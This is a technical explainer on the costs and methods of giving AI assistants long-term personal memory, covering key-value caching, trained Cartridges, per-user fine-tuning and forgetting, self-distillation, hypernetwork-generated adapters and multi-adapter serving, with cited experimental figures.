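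Agents that work on long tasks can keep their own files. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a folder before it starts a task and can create, change or delete files there. The files remain for the next session. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends two kinds of file: short notes that are always in the context window, and detailed documentation that the agent opens only when needed. In the post's example, an agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each. If half of a million-token window is free for notes, that space fills up in 50 days. According to the post, a better model should be out by then to compress the notes.

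### What a long memory costs

The model has to process these texts like any others. For each token, every layer of the example model computes two lists of 1,024 numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. The key-value cache stores these lists at two bytes per number:

cache per token = 80 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes

A memory of 20,000 tokens therefore takes up about 6.6 gigabytes while in use. The same memory takes up only 80 kilobytes as text.

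The table shows the cost of having the example model read memories of different lengths, including the extra attention computation for longer texts. The last column assumes five conversations a day, with the memory read once per conversation.

| Length of memory | Key-value cache | Reading it once | Reading it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.66 GB | 0.04 cents | $0.73 |
| 20,000 tokens | 6.6 GB | 0.47 cents | $8.50 |
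| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 5.5 cents | $100 |
| 1 million tokens | 330 GB | $2.04 | $3,700 |

The heavy user and the model write a million tokens to each other in 50 days. The last row is hypothetical, since a text that long exceeds Llama 3's context window and newer designs would need much less computation to read it. But reading even the 20,000-token memory costs more than five times as much as the arithmetic for the conversations themselves, which costs $1.50.

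Long memories also make it more expensive to write replies. A server with eight H100s has about 500 gigabytes left for caches after loading the model, enough to serve about 76 users at once with 20,000-token memories, or 760 with 2,000-token memories, before counting the space their conversations need. When a batch holds fewer users, the cost of fetching the weights is split among fewer people. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one H100. The model's maximum throughput fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

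Summaries are much cheaper to use, but writing them also costs money. Suppose the example model reads the user's 20,000 tokens every night, along with the old summary, and writes a new summary of 2,000 tokens. At 40% utilization for reading and 10% for writing, this costs about three quarters of a cent a night, or $2.70 a year. For 100 million such users, the total would be $270 million a year. This helps explain why paying customers got dreaming first. OpenAI began offering it to free users only after cutting the computation it needed for them to about a fifth of what it had been.

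### Reusing the cache

Without prompt caching, the model would have to process the memory again for every message, and the costs in the table would be several times higher. With caching, the provider keeps the key-value cache after an answer, and if the next request starts with the same text, the model processes only the new text.

The text has to match the cached text from the first token, because above the lowest layer a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Changing one word makes the cache useless from that word on. Developers therefore start with the general instructions, which are the same for all users, then add the memory, and then the conversation. Retrieved passages are better placed near the end, since they change from question to question.

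With five messages in each conversation, the heavy user sends 25 messages a day. Without caching, the example model would have to read the 20,000-token memory for every message, which would cost $43 a year. With caching, it would read the memory only at the start of each conversation, for $8.50 a year.

But keeping the cache takes up a twelfth of an H100's memory, and a twelfth of the chip's rent is 16 cents an hour. If other users need that space, keeping the cache for two minutes costs more than deleting it and reading the user's saved memory again. A provider can move the cache to ordinary computer memory or a disk, which costs less, but loading it back takes time. Caching is therefore most useful for messages that follow each other quickly.

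Customers get part of the saving. OpenAI's 75% discount on recently processed text lowers the price of GPT-4.1 input from $2 to 50 cents per million tokens. A developer who builds an assistant on GPT-4.1 would pay $1 a day at full price to send the 20,000-token memory with 25 messages, or 40 cents if all but the first message of each conversation get the discount. That is still $146 a year for one user, so the developer has good reason to keep the memory short.

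### What gets lost

A short memory has to leave things out. After a year, a 2,000-token summary has one token for every 3,650 in the heavy user's conversations. If each nightly rewrite kept 99% of the details in the old summary, only 3% of the details from the first day would remain after a year. If each kept 99.9%, 69% would remain. Real summaries don't lose details at random, and people repeat what matters to them. The details most likely to be lost are those that seem minor at first and become important months later, such as a side effect of a medicine. An assistant that still has the original conversations can search them for a lost detail, but only if something prompts it to.

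Retrieval has a different weakness. It finds passages that resemble the question, so it can miss relevant ones that don't. Someone who asks for ideas for a weekend away may have mentioned a month earlier that they had lost their job. That should affect the answer, but the remark has little in common with a question about travel. Questions that require counting are also hard, because the program has to find every relevant passage. If it misses one of a user's doctor's appointments in March, it will give the wrong total.

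Putting the whole history into the context window avoids both problems, but models often overlook details in long texts. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) tested this with LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions that each come with a long conversation history. The model answered 22.2% correctly with the whole history in the window, compared with 47.4% using A-Mem and 46.4% using SimpleMem, two systems that build a memory first. The difference was smaller on another test, BEAM-100K, where the model scored 24.4% with the whole history, 33.5% with A-Mem and 29.0% with SimpleMem. Using the whole history was also the most expensive method in this experiment. A LongMemEval-S history is about 115,000 tokens long, so reading one with the example model would cost almost 5 cents. A model that handles long texts better could narrow or reverse the gap in scores.

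Too much memory can also worsen answers to unrelated questions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a small trial with an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5 mentioned it every time. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, makes a similar complaint about accumulated memories and advises users to clean them up regularly. Both accounts are personal impressions, but they fit the known difficulty of selecting which notes are relevant to each request.

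### How well assistants remember

LongMemEval-S tests five abilities: finding a stated fact, combining information from several conversations, noticing that a fact has changed, reasoning about dates, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) compared seven memory systems and found scores from 41.4% to 68.4%. Its own system, MemLoc, scored highest, and the widely used Mem0 scored 42.0%. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives a range of 68 to 85% for published results, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test.

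Some of this variation comes from the grading. Grading by matching words is unreliable. In one case, the correct answer was "2", and a system that answered "Two doctors" and described both got 7.7 points out of 100. Most researchers therefore let another model judge the answers, but judges differ too. MemSkill, another of the seven systems, scored 59.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 54.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MemLoc came first with all four judges in the paper, so its first place is more reliable than the percentages. *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (2026) examines a related problem in tests of retrieval alone, whose results depend on whether a system gets credit for finding the user's original remark or a rewritten note based on it.

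The models that write the answers are often old or small. *Scalaris* (November 2026) used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to build the memories and GPT-5 mini to answer. These scores are useful for comparing memory systems, but they probably understate what the same systems could do with a leading model of late 2026.

OpenAI's own tests are closer to what users get. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists these scores for ChatGPT:

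| Ability | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

All three improved a lot in a year. Following preferences now has the lowest score, with ChatGPT still failing in nearly three of ten cases. The low score is plausible because the assistant has to notice that a preference applies even when the request doesn't mention it. OpenAI designed the tests and chose which results to publish, so they are better evidence of progress than of how often memory works in everyday use. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) reports that memory raised agents' performance by 39% in an internal Anthropic test, which has the same limitation.

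Even a perfect score on LongMemEval-S would not show that an assistant understands a person. *Beyond Recall* points out that every correct answer is a fact someone stated in the conversation, and no question tests whether the system has learned how the user reasons. PersonaMem, which *Beyond Memory Construction* uses, comes closer to testing understanding, with 589 questions about individual users and an average of 26,000 tokens of history. People disagree about whether better memory could make up for not training a model on the user.

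### A trained cache instead of a long text

Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid both rereading a long text and changing the model's weights by training a small key-value cache to stand in for the text. They call this cache a Cartridge. It has the same form as an ordinary cache, but its numbers come from training. A Cartridge the size of a 500-token cache can replace a text of many thousands of tokens.

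The obvious way to train it is to have the model predict the text itself. This produced a cache that reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on other kinds of questions about it. The team got better results with a method called self-study:

1. The program takes a piece of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and puts it in the context window.
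2. The model writes a question or request about the piece, then answers it.
3. The program runs the same conversation again with the Cartridge in place of the piece.
4. It compares the probabilities for each next token in the two versions, and adjusts the Cartridge to make them more similar.

The requests include summaries, creative tasks and possible uses of the text, so the Cartridge has to support more than recall. On average, Cartridges matched the quality of keeping the full text in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. At that ratio, the example model's 20,000-token memory would shrink from 6.6 gigabytes to about 0.17. However, the tests used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and mostly documents such as medical records and research papers, not years of chat.

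Training a Cartridge for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, which costs $8 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the time grows in proportion to parameter count, training one for the example model would cost $70. That is not worth spending on a memory that costs $8.50 a year to read. A Cartridge for a 128,000-token text would pay for itself in eight months, as long as the text didn't change.

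A user's history changes every day, and a single Cartridge has to be retrained whenever its text changes. One option is to train a separate Cartridge for each month or project and load several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined pairs of Cartridges without further training, and the model could answer questions that required both documents. But Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that this works poorly with larger numbers. They trained 20 Cartridges separately, each on one patient's records. With only the right Cartridge loaded, the model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it answered 26.0% correctly, which is worse than with no records at all. When they trained the Cartridges together, so that the model had to find the right one among the others, accuracy with all 20 loaded was 77.8%. Training them together works for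 a fixed collection of documents, but a new Cartridge every month would presumably need some training alongside the old ones.

The loss from compression depends on the kind of text. These are the scores of Hardalov and colleagues with the right document or Cartridge loaded:

| Text | No text | Full text | 2 times smaller | 20 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
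| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Company earnings reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

Stories lose little even when the cache is a hundredth of the size, but earnings reports, with their tables of exact figures, lose most of their value. Personal histories contain both narrative and exact details, so a Cartridge would probably preserve the general course of someone's work or illness better than dates, doses and amounts of money. An assistant could keep those details as ordinary notes.

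Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same material to compare storing a text in the cache with storing it in added weights. When both were about 0.6 gigabytes, the Cartridge did better than the adapter on questions about the text. It also did less damage to the model's existing knowledge. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3.

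## Teaching the weights about one user

A provider pays again every time the model rereads a memory. If the model had the same information in its weights, it could answer without the extra text. The training is cheap, too. For the heavy user's 7.3 million tokens a year, the calculation is:

- Compute: 6 × 70 billion × 7.3 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Chip time: 3.1 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ = 2.2 GPU-hours
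- Cost: 2.2 × $2 = about $4

Training only a LoRA adapter would bring this down to about $3.

### Training compared with rereading

Training a model on a text once takes as much compute as having it read the text three times. If one pass were enough for the model to remember the text, training would take less compute than rereading it in each conversation, as long as at least four conversations needed it.

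It usually takes much more than that. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on single encyclopedia passages and asked it questions about them. Training on the bare passage raised the share of correct answers from 32.7% to only 33.5%. Models learn a fact more reliably from many wordings, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025) used 64 paraphrases of each fact. Paraphrases cost more than repeating the same text because a model has to write them first. On the example model, at 10% utilization for writing, a million tokens of paraphrases cost $0.79 to write and $0.59 to train on, together as much as seven readings.

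| Training | Cost for a year's text | Readings for the same money | Break-even at five readings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | $4 | 3 | Under a day |
| 10 passes | $43 | 30 | 6 days |
| 100 passes | $430 | 300 | 2 months |
| 10 paraphrases | $100 | 70 | 2 weeks |
| 100 paraphrases | $1,000 | 700 | 20 weeks |

The break-even times assume that the model would otherwise read the same text in every conversation, but a year of conversations wouldn't fit in the context window. The realistic alternative is something like the 20,000-token memory, which costs $8.50 a year to read. Ten training passes over the whole history cost as much as reading that memory for five years, and 100 passes cost as much as reading it for fifty.

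Training on the memory alone is a better deal. A hundred paraphrases of 20,000 tokens would cost $2.75 and pay for themselves in about four months if the facts stay the same. When the user moves house, a program can correct a note instantly, but the model needs more training to replace the old address in its weights.

### Little data and few clear signals

Some customers, such as law firms, could afford even the $1,000 option. The harder problem is what the model would learn from the text.

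Suppose the user writes 5,000 of the 20,000 tokens a day and the model writes the rest. Training on the model's answers would mostly teach it to repeat them, including the mistakes. Training on the user's messages would teach it to write like the user, which helps with drafting letters but not with answering questions. Users rarely say whether the last answer was good, and one who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

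Corrections are more useful, but they are rare and short. A user who asks once for answers without bullet points wants that to apply to thousands of later requests, though perhaps not to a request for a shopping list. Lin and colleagues point out that repeated training is more likely to damage a model's general abilities when the data is this small and narrow.

This damage is called catastrophic forgetting. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means updating a model from new experience without losing what it learned earlier. An ordinary feed-forward layer uses every weight to process every token, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects unrelated answers, and nothing in the new data corrects these side effects.

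Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) followed this process step by step in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*. They took three models with about a billion parameters each, small enough for a laptop, and trained one rank-8 adapter per model on three tasks in a row: classifying central-bank statements by their stance on interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples, which the models went through once. After every stage, the team tested all three tasks. The table gives the average of the three scores. The first row is calculated from the changes they report.

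| Stage | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 43% | 38% |
| After central-bank statements | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| After science questions | 44% | 58% | 61% |
| After arithmetic | 32% | 49% | 59% |

Gemma ended up worse than it started, while Llama and Qwen kept part of their gains. Later training lowered Gemma's scores on the earlier tasks by an average of 19 points and Llama's by 5, but raised Qwen's by 3.

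The arithmetic stage even made the models worse at arithmetic. Gemma's score fell from 37% before any training to 14%, and Llama's fell from 51% to 24%. This is probably because the training examples contained only the final number, so the models learned to skip the working. A user's records could easily have the same defect, since people tend to save results but not the steps that led to them.

The order of the tasks also mattered. Gemma finished at 41% instead of 32% when arithmetic came first. Paula and colleagues used benchmark tasks in place of real users' data, which probably differ more from each other than one person's working days do. They also didn't search for better training settings. Their results are therefore better evidence that the damage varies between models than of its size for a typical user.

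*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) comes closer to the real case by training a small model on one person's collection of texts. The model became worse at following instructions, as one would expect, because personal texts are mostly documents and training on them pushes an assistant back towards merely continuing documents.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training with the new data. Mixing in an equal amount of general text would only double the $4 cost. But Lin and colleagues consider replay hard to sustain, because the body of earlier material keeps growing and current models go through many training stages, each producing abilities that have to be preserved. Outsiders who adapt an open-weight model often don't have the original training data.

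### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues limited the damage by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For every token, four lookups each pick the 32 slots whose keys fit best, and the layer outputs a weighted mix of their values. Any given answer leaves most slots unused.

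Training all the slots that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. The program therefore ranks the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (c ÷ C) × ln((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

Here c is the number of times the model used the slot while processing the new text, C is its total number of slot uses on that text, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and b is the number of those batches in which it used the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 comparison batches. A slot that accounts for 1% of the uses on the new text and appears in only nine comparison batches scores 0.046. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the model used it on the new text. The program trains the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, about half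 a million weights, and leaves everything else unchanged.

The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured forgetting on a separate set of general questions. The score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from a simpler rule for updating the weights. That rule reduced forgetting with the sparse method but reduced learning with the other two. When all three used the same rule, the sparse method still caused the least forgetting.

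Most existing models lack memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to a finished Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters by replacing three of its feed-forward layers. This damaged the model, so they had to train the new layers on thousands of general conversations before teaching it anything new. Sparse updates then harmed its mathematics and general knowledge less than full fine-tuning did. A provider would presumably need to do this repair only once for all users, but nobody has shown how well it works on a large model.

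The experiments also tested factual recall, for which notes and retrieval already work. Lin and colleagues accept this. They say they want models to learn from mistakes and feedback, where looking up an old episode is not enough, but they have not yet tested that.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Another way to limit forgetting is to change the training text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Both methods could reach the same score on a new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened the model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning left them nearly intact.

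A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in a formal style 30% of the time, correctly in a casual style 10% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning suppresses the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, which leads to 75% formal and 25% casual answers. Fine-tuning on casual examples leads to 100% casual answers. Both models are now always right, but the fine-tuned one has moved further from the original. The KL divergence measures how far:

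divergence = sum of p(new) × ln(p(new) ÷ p(old))

This measure is 0.92 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after fine-tuning. In a small image-recognition network, which was hundreds of times cheaper to train than a language model, it accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version with the old and new probabilities exchanged accounted for 96%. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor. In language models, the exchanged version accounted for 71%, so other factors matter too.

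The results of Paula and colleagues only partly fit this. The models that had moved furthest from their starting point tended to score lowest when arithmetic came last, but distance and score had little connection when arithmetic came first.

Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can have the same advantage. When the team fine-tuned the image network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A model should therefore forget less if it trains on text close to what it would have written. This is awkward for personal training, because a user who always wants casual answers is asking for the kind of shift that causes forgetting.

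Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turned the idea into a method that needs no reward. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher gets the same question together with an example of a good answer.
3. The program calculates which probabilities the teacher would have given at each token of the student's answer.
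4. It shifts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Because the student trains on its own answers, it stays closer to its old behaviour than if it copied the example. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining from 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Some questions asked for facts directly, and others required the model to use them, for example to list the countries that had needed international aid.

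| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The low scores in the first row suggest that simply training on a user's raw history would work poorly. Self-distillation did almost as well as giving the model the right article. It also let one model learn three skills in a row while keeping the earlier ones, although the model still lost some of its other abilities.

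Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as many FLOP as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, mainly because the student model has to generate answers. One pass over the heavy user's year would then cost about $17 instead of $4. The method also depends on a teacher that can make good use of an example. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model, and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

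Self-distillation has had mixed results in models that reason at length. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one such model on medical questions, using examples that contained no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its answers and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, much like the arithmetic failure described above, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases where self-distillation fails in such models.

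All of these experiments used expert answers as examples, but users rarely supply those. A user's correction might work instead, if the teacher could see the user's next message. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one method, SDPO, that learns from users' follow-up messages. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave user conversations to future work.

### Models that write their own training text

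Zweiger and colleagues tried to improve the paraphrases. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on that list, then tests the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Over many passages, reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of lists that led to the best scores.

The model answered 39.7% of the questions correctly after training on lists it wrote before this practice, and 47.0% after training on lists it wrote following the practice. It answered 46.3% correctly after training on lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The model's own lists gave better results than GPT-4.1's after two rounds of practice. When the model learned 200 passages at once, the gain from practice shrank from seven percentage points to three.

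Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to train and test a model each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists each would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. A provider could do this once for all users, since the model learns the general skill of writing study notes. After that, each user's data would require only writing the notes and fine-tuning on them.

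But the practice requires questions with known answers, which a benchmark provides for its encyclopedia passages but a user's chats don't include. The model could write its own questions, as Zweiger and colleagues suggest, though it might overlook details the user cares about. SEAL also does nothing to prevent forgetting. When the team taught the model one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

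### Weights that change during reading

All these methods train the model in a separate step after a conversation. In test-time training, the model instead updates some of its weights while it processes a text, by predicting each next token and learning from the errors. The weights then store some of the information the key-value cache would otherwise hold, so the compute needed to generate each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

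*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) prepares a model for this during its original training by looking for starting weights that let it learn quickly. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted long texts as well as a transformer with full attention, and was 2.7 times faster with 128,000 tokens in the window. A model with a low average loss may still fail to recall a particular name or date, because such details make up a small share of the tokens.

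Google's Titans design has a separate memory module that learns as the model reads. *Nested Learning* (2025) builds on it with an architecture called Hope, in which parts of the memory update at different rates. The fast parts can follow the current conversation while the slow parts keep what has proved useful over a longer period. The paper reports better continual learning but also describes forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard old information to make room for new.

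In principle, a provider could use test-time training as a form of personal memory by saving the changed weights at the end of a conversation and loading them for the next one. But the model would then have to keep a user's history intact over millions of tokens, far more than the 128,000 in the speed test.

### A second network that writes the adapter

A provider could also avoid training for each user by training one extra network, called a hypernetwork, that turns text into an adapter. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built one with 309 million parameters for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Gemma reads a document, and the hypernetwork takes the intermediate results from each layer and computes the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter for that layer. They trained the hypernetwork on many documents, adjusting it so that Gemma with each document's adapter gave nearly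 the same answers as Gemma with that document in its context window.

After that, a new document needs no training at all. On a standard reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in front of it. On a sample of 100 passages, the team compared this with training a separate adapter for each passage on 100 generated questions:

| Method | Share of the score with the full text | Time per passage |
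|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Separate training | 65% | 10.5 minutes |

Separate training would probably perform as well with more questions, but it would take even longer. The hypernetwork also handled documents of up to 32,000 tokens, although the longest document in its training had about 2,300.

A whole personal history would require a very large adapter. The hypernetwork processes a long document in pieces of 8,000 tokens, makes a rank-8 adapter for each, and joins these adapters into one of higher rank. The heavy user's year would fill about 900 pieces and produce an adapter of rank 7,300. In the example model, the adapter's matrices would be larger than the ones they adjust. *Latent Merger* (2026) studies how to combine adapters from separate documents into one, which might avoid this growth.

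Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their network treats every later question as being about the document. That is harmless for someone studying a contract, but in a personal assistant, where the adapter would always be active, it could bring the user's history into answers where it doesn't belong.

Xie and colleagues designed their hypernetwork for a stream of conversations. It stores a summary of the user in a fixed number of values. When new conversations arrive, it processes only those, updates the summary and computes a new adapter from the result, so the storage and the computation per update don't grow over the years. A learned gate controls how much of the old summary is kept in each update. To save computation, the program can wait until the current adapter gets noticeably worse at predicting what the user does.

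In tests on fixed histories with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 74.2% on three tasks that required choosing between options, such as how a user would tag a film. The same model averaged 55.7% without personal data, 62.5% with the full history in the context window and 64.8% with separate fine-tuning for each user. On writing tasks, the overlap with what the user had written barely improved, from 0.360 to 0.370 on a scale up to 1. Xie and colleagues report that quality also held up over long streams.

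### How far the methods have been scaled

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

| Method | Largest language model in these tests | Can it be added to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion parameters | Yes, after replacing layers and repairing the damage |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Yes |
| Self-written training text | 7 billion | Yes |
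| Test-time training | 3 billion | It needs special training beforehand |
| Hypernetwork | 284 billion | Yes, with a separately trained network |

*Internalizer* (2026) used a hypernetwork to write adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller counterpart of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's top prediction for the document's next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The hypernetwork can be moved to a new base model by retraining only its first and last layers, which would ease the problem of adapters becoming useless when a provider replaces the base model. But reproducing a text is a weak test of understanding it, as the first attempts at training Cartridges showed.

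Cursor's training hints for Composer 2.5 are another form of self-distillation, already applied to a larger base model with a trillion parameters. Cursor used the hints to improve one model for all its customers, and automatic checks to find its mistakes. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still store information about each person as text.

It is hard to predict how much a frontier model would forget if it learned from one user. *RL's Razor* cites studies in which larger models were more robust, while *From Retrieval to Weights* cites others in which forgetting did not change steadily with size. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that the gains from self-distillation grew with each larger model they tried. That is a reason for some optimism, but their largest model had a fifth as many parameters as the example model.

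## What it costs to run a different model for each user

A provider that trained a version of its model for every user would also have to run all those versions. Training the example model on a year of the heavy user's text costs about $4, but running a separate copy for that person would cost more than $100 a year, and far more if the chips sat idle between messages. The running cost depends mostly on how many of the model's weights users can share.

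### Why a shared model is cheap to run

For each token a model writes, the chips have to fetch all its weights from memory. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 terabytes per second. For a single user of the 140-gigabyte example model, this gives:

- Time per token: 140 ÷ 26,800 = 5.2 milliseconds
- Speed: about 190 tokens per second, or 690,000 per hour
- Cost: 8 × $2 ÷ 0.69 million = about $23 per million tokens

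The arithmetic for one token would take these chips only 0.02 milliseconds at peak speed, so they spend nearly all their time reading weights. With batching, a chip can multiply each weight it reads by numbers from 100 conversations almost as quickly as by numbers from one. All 100 users then get a token every 5.2 milliseconds, and the cost falls to 23 cents per million tokens. Above about 120 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading (at 40% utilization), so adding users saves little more.

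*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 32 increased the time per step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, but from 17 to 34 milliseconds for longer ones. Long texts benefit less because the chips also have to read each conversation's key-value cache for every token, and users can't share these caches.

| Users in the batch | Cache per user | Data read per step | Cost per million tokens |
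|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not counted | 140 GB | $23 |
| 100 | Not counted | 140 GB | $0.23 |
| 100 | 2,000 tokens | 206 GB | $0.34 |
| 76 (all that fit) | 20,000 tokens | 638 GB | $1.39 |

Real costs are higher, because chips don't reach their full memory speed and there aren't always enough users to fill a batch.

Giving each user a full private copy would lose the saving from sharing a model. The chips would have to read 140 gigabytes per user for every token, so the cost would return to $23 per million tokens. If the model writes 15,000 of the heavy user's 20,000 daily tokens, that user would cost $127 a year, compared with about $2 on a shared model with short conversations. Writing those 15,000 tokens would take the server 79 seconds a day. For the rest of the day, the provider would have to load other users' copies, at 140 gigabytes each, or pay $384 a day for a mostly idle server.

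### One set of weights, many adapters

LoRA adapters keep most of the saving because the large matrices stay the same for everyone. For an input x, each adapted matrix produces:

output = W × x + (α ÷ r) × B × (A × x)

The program calculates the first term for the whole batch at once, then calculates the second term with each user's own A and B and adds the two. A provider could instead add B × A to W in advance, which saves the extra step, but then each user needs their own copy of W.

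In the example model, the second term adds only 0.3% to the arithmetic. The extra reading matters more, because a hundred different adapters of 0.4 gigabytes each add 41 gigabytes to the 206 in the table and raise the cost from 34 to 41 cents per million tokens. For the heavy user, that is about 40 cents a year.

This estimate assumes that chips handle many small multiplications as efficiently as one large one. But early software started a separate operation on the chip for each request, which left most of the chip idle, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Punica groups requests that use the same adapter and processes all the groups in one operation. It achieved 12 times the throughput of the serving systems of the time and added 2 milliseconds per token. Copying an adapter from the server's main memory to the chip took about 2 milliseconds,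 while one step of text generation took about 30, so other users' requests could continue while a new adapter loaded.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to manage the chip memory that caches and adapters share. Caches and adapters differ in size and are constantly loaded and removed, which leaves gaps in memory that are too small to use. S-LoRA divides the memory into equal pages, each holding one list of numbers as long as the model's width. A cache table for 500 tokens takes 500 pages and a rank-16 matrix takes 16, and both can use any free pages. S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and uses the queue of requests to fetch the ones it will need next.

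The team compared S-LoRA with two simpler methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, using rank-8 adapters and one A100, the chip before the H100. The figures are requests per second:

| Adapters | S-LoRA | A merged copy per adapter | One adapter at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

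S-LoRA's throughput fell by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The decline levels off because each batch holds a limited number of requests, and therefore of different adapters, however many are stored in main memory.

### What later systems added

Researchers have since built many successors. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines 62 systems, half of them from 2026. Their reported gains are hard to compare, partly because vLLM, a popular serving program, was run in at least five different ways across the 27 papers that used it as a baseline. One system's 57.9-fold gain was over merged copies of the model, while EpiLoRA was only 5 to 9% faster than vLLM's own adapter support after tuning. The EpiLoRA comparison is more useful to a provider today, because vLLM and its rival SGLang have adopted the main ideas of the 2023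 systems. It suggests that ordinary software already captures most of the available saving, at least with the 32 adapters in that test.

Few tests come close to one adapter per person. The median system used 20 adapters in its main experiment, and only ten systems ran 1,000 or more. The largest collection is in Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), which built a million adapters without an error and served small selections of them. Loading new adapters sometimes slowed service for users whose adapters were already loaded. *MinT* addressed this by loading each new adapter in the background and making it available only when it was ready.

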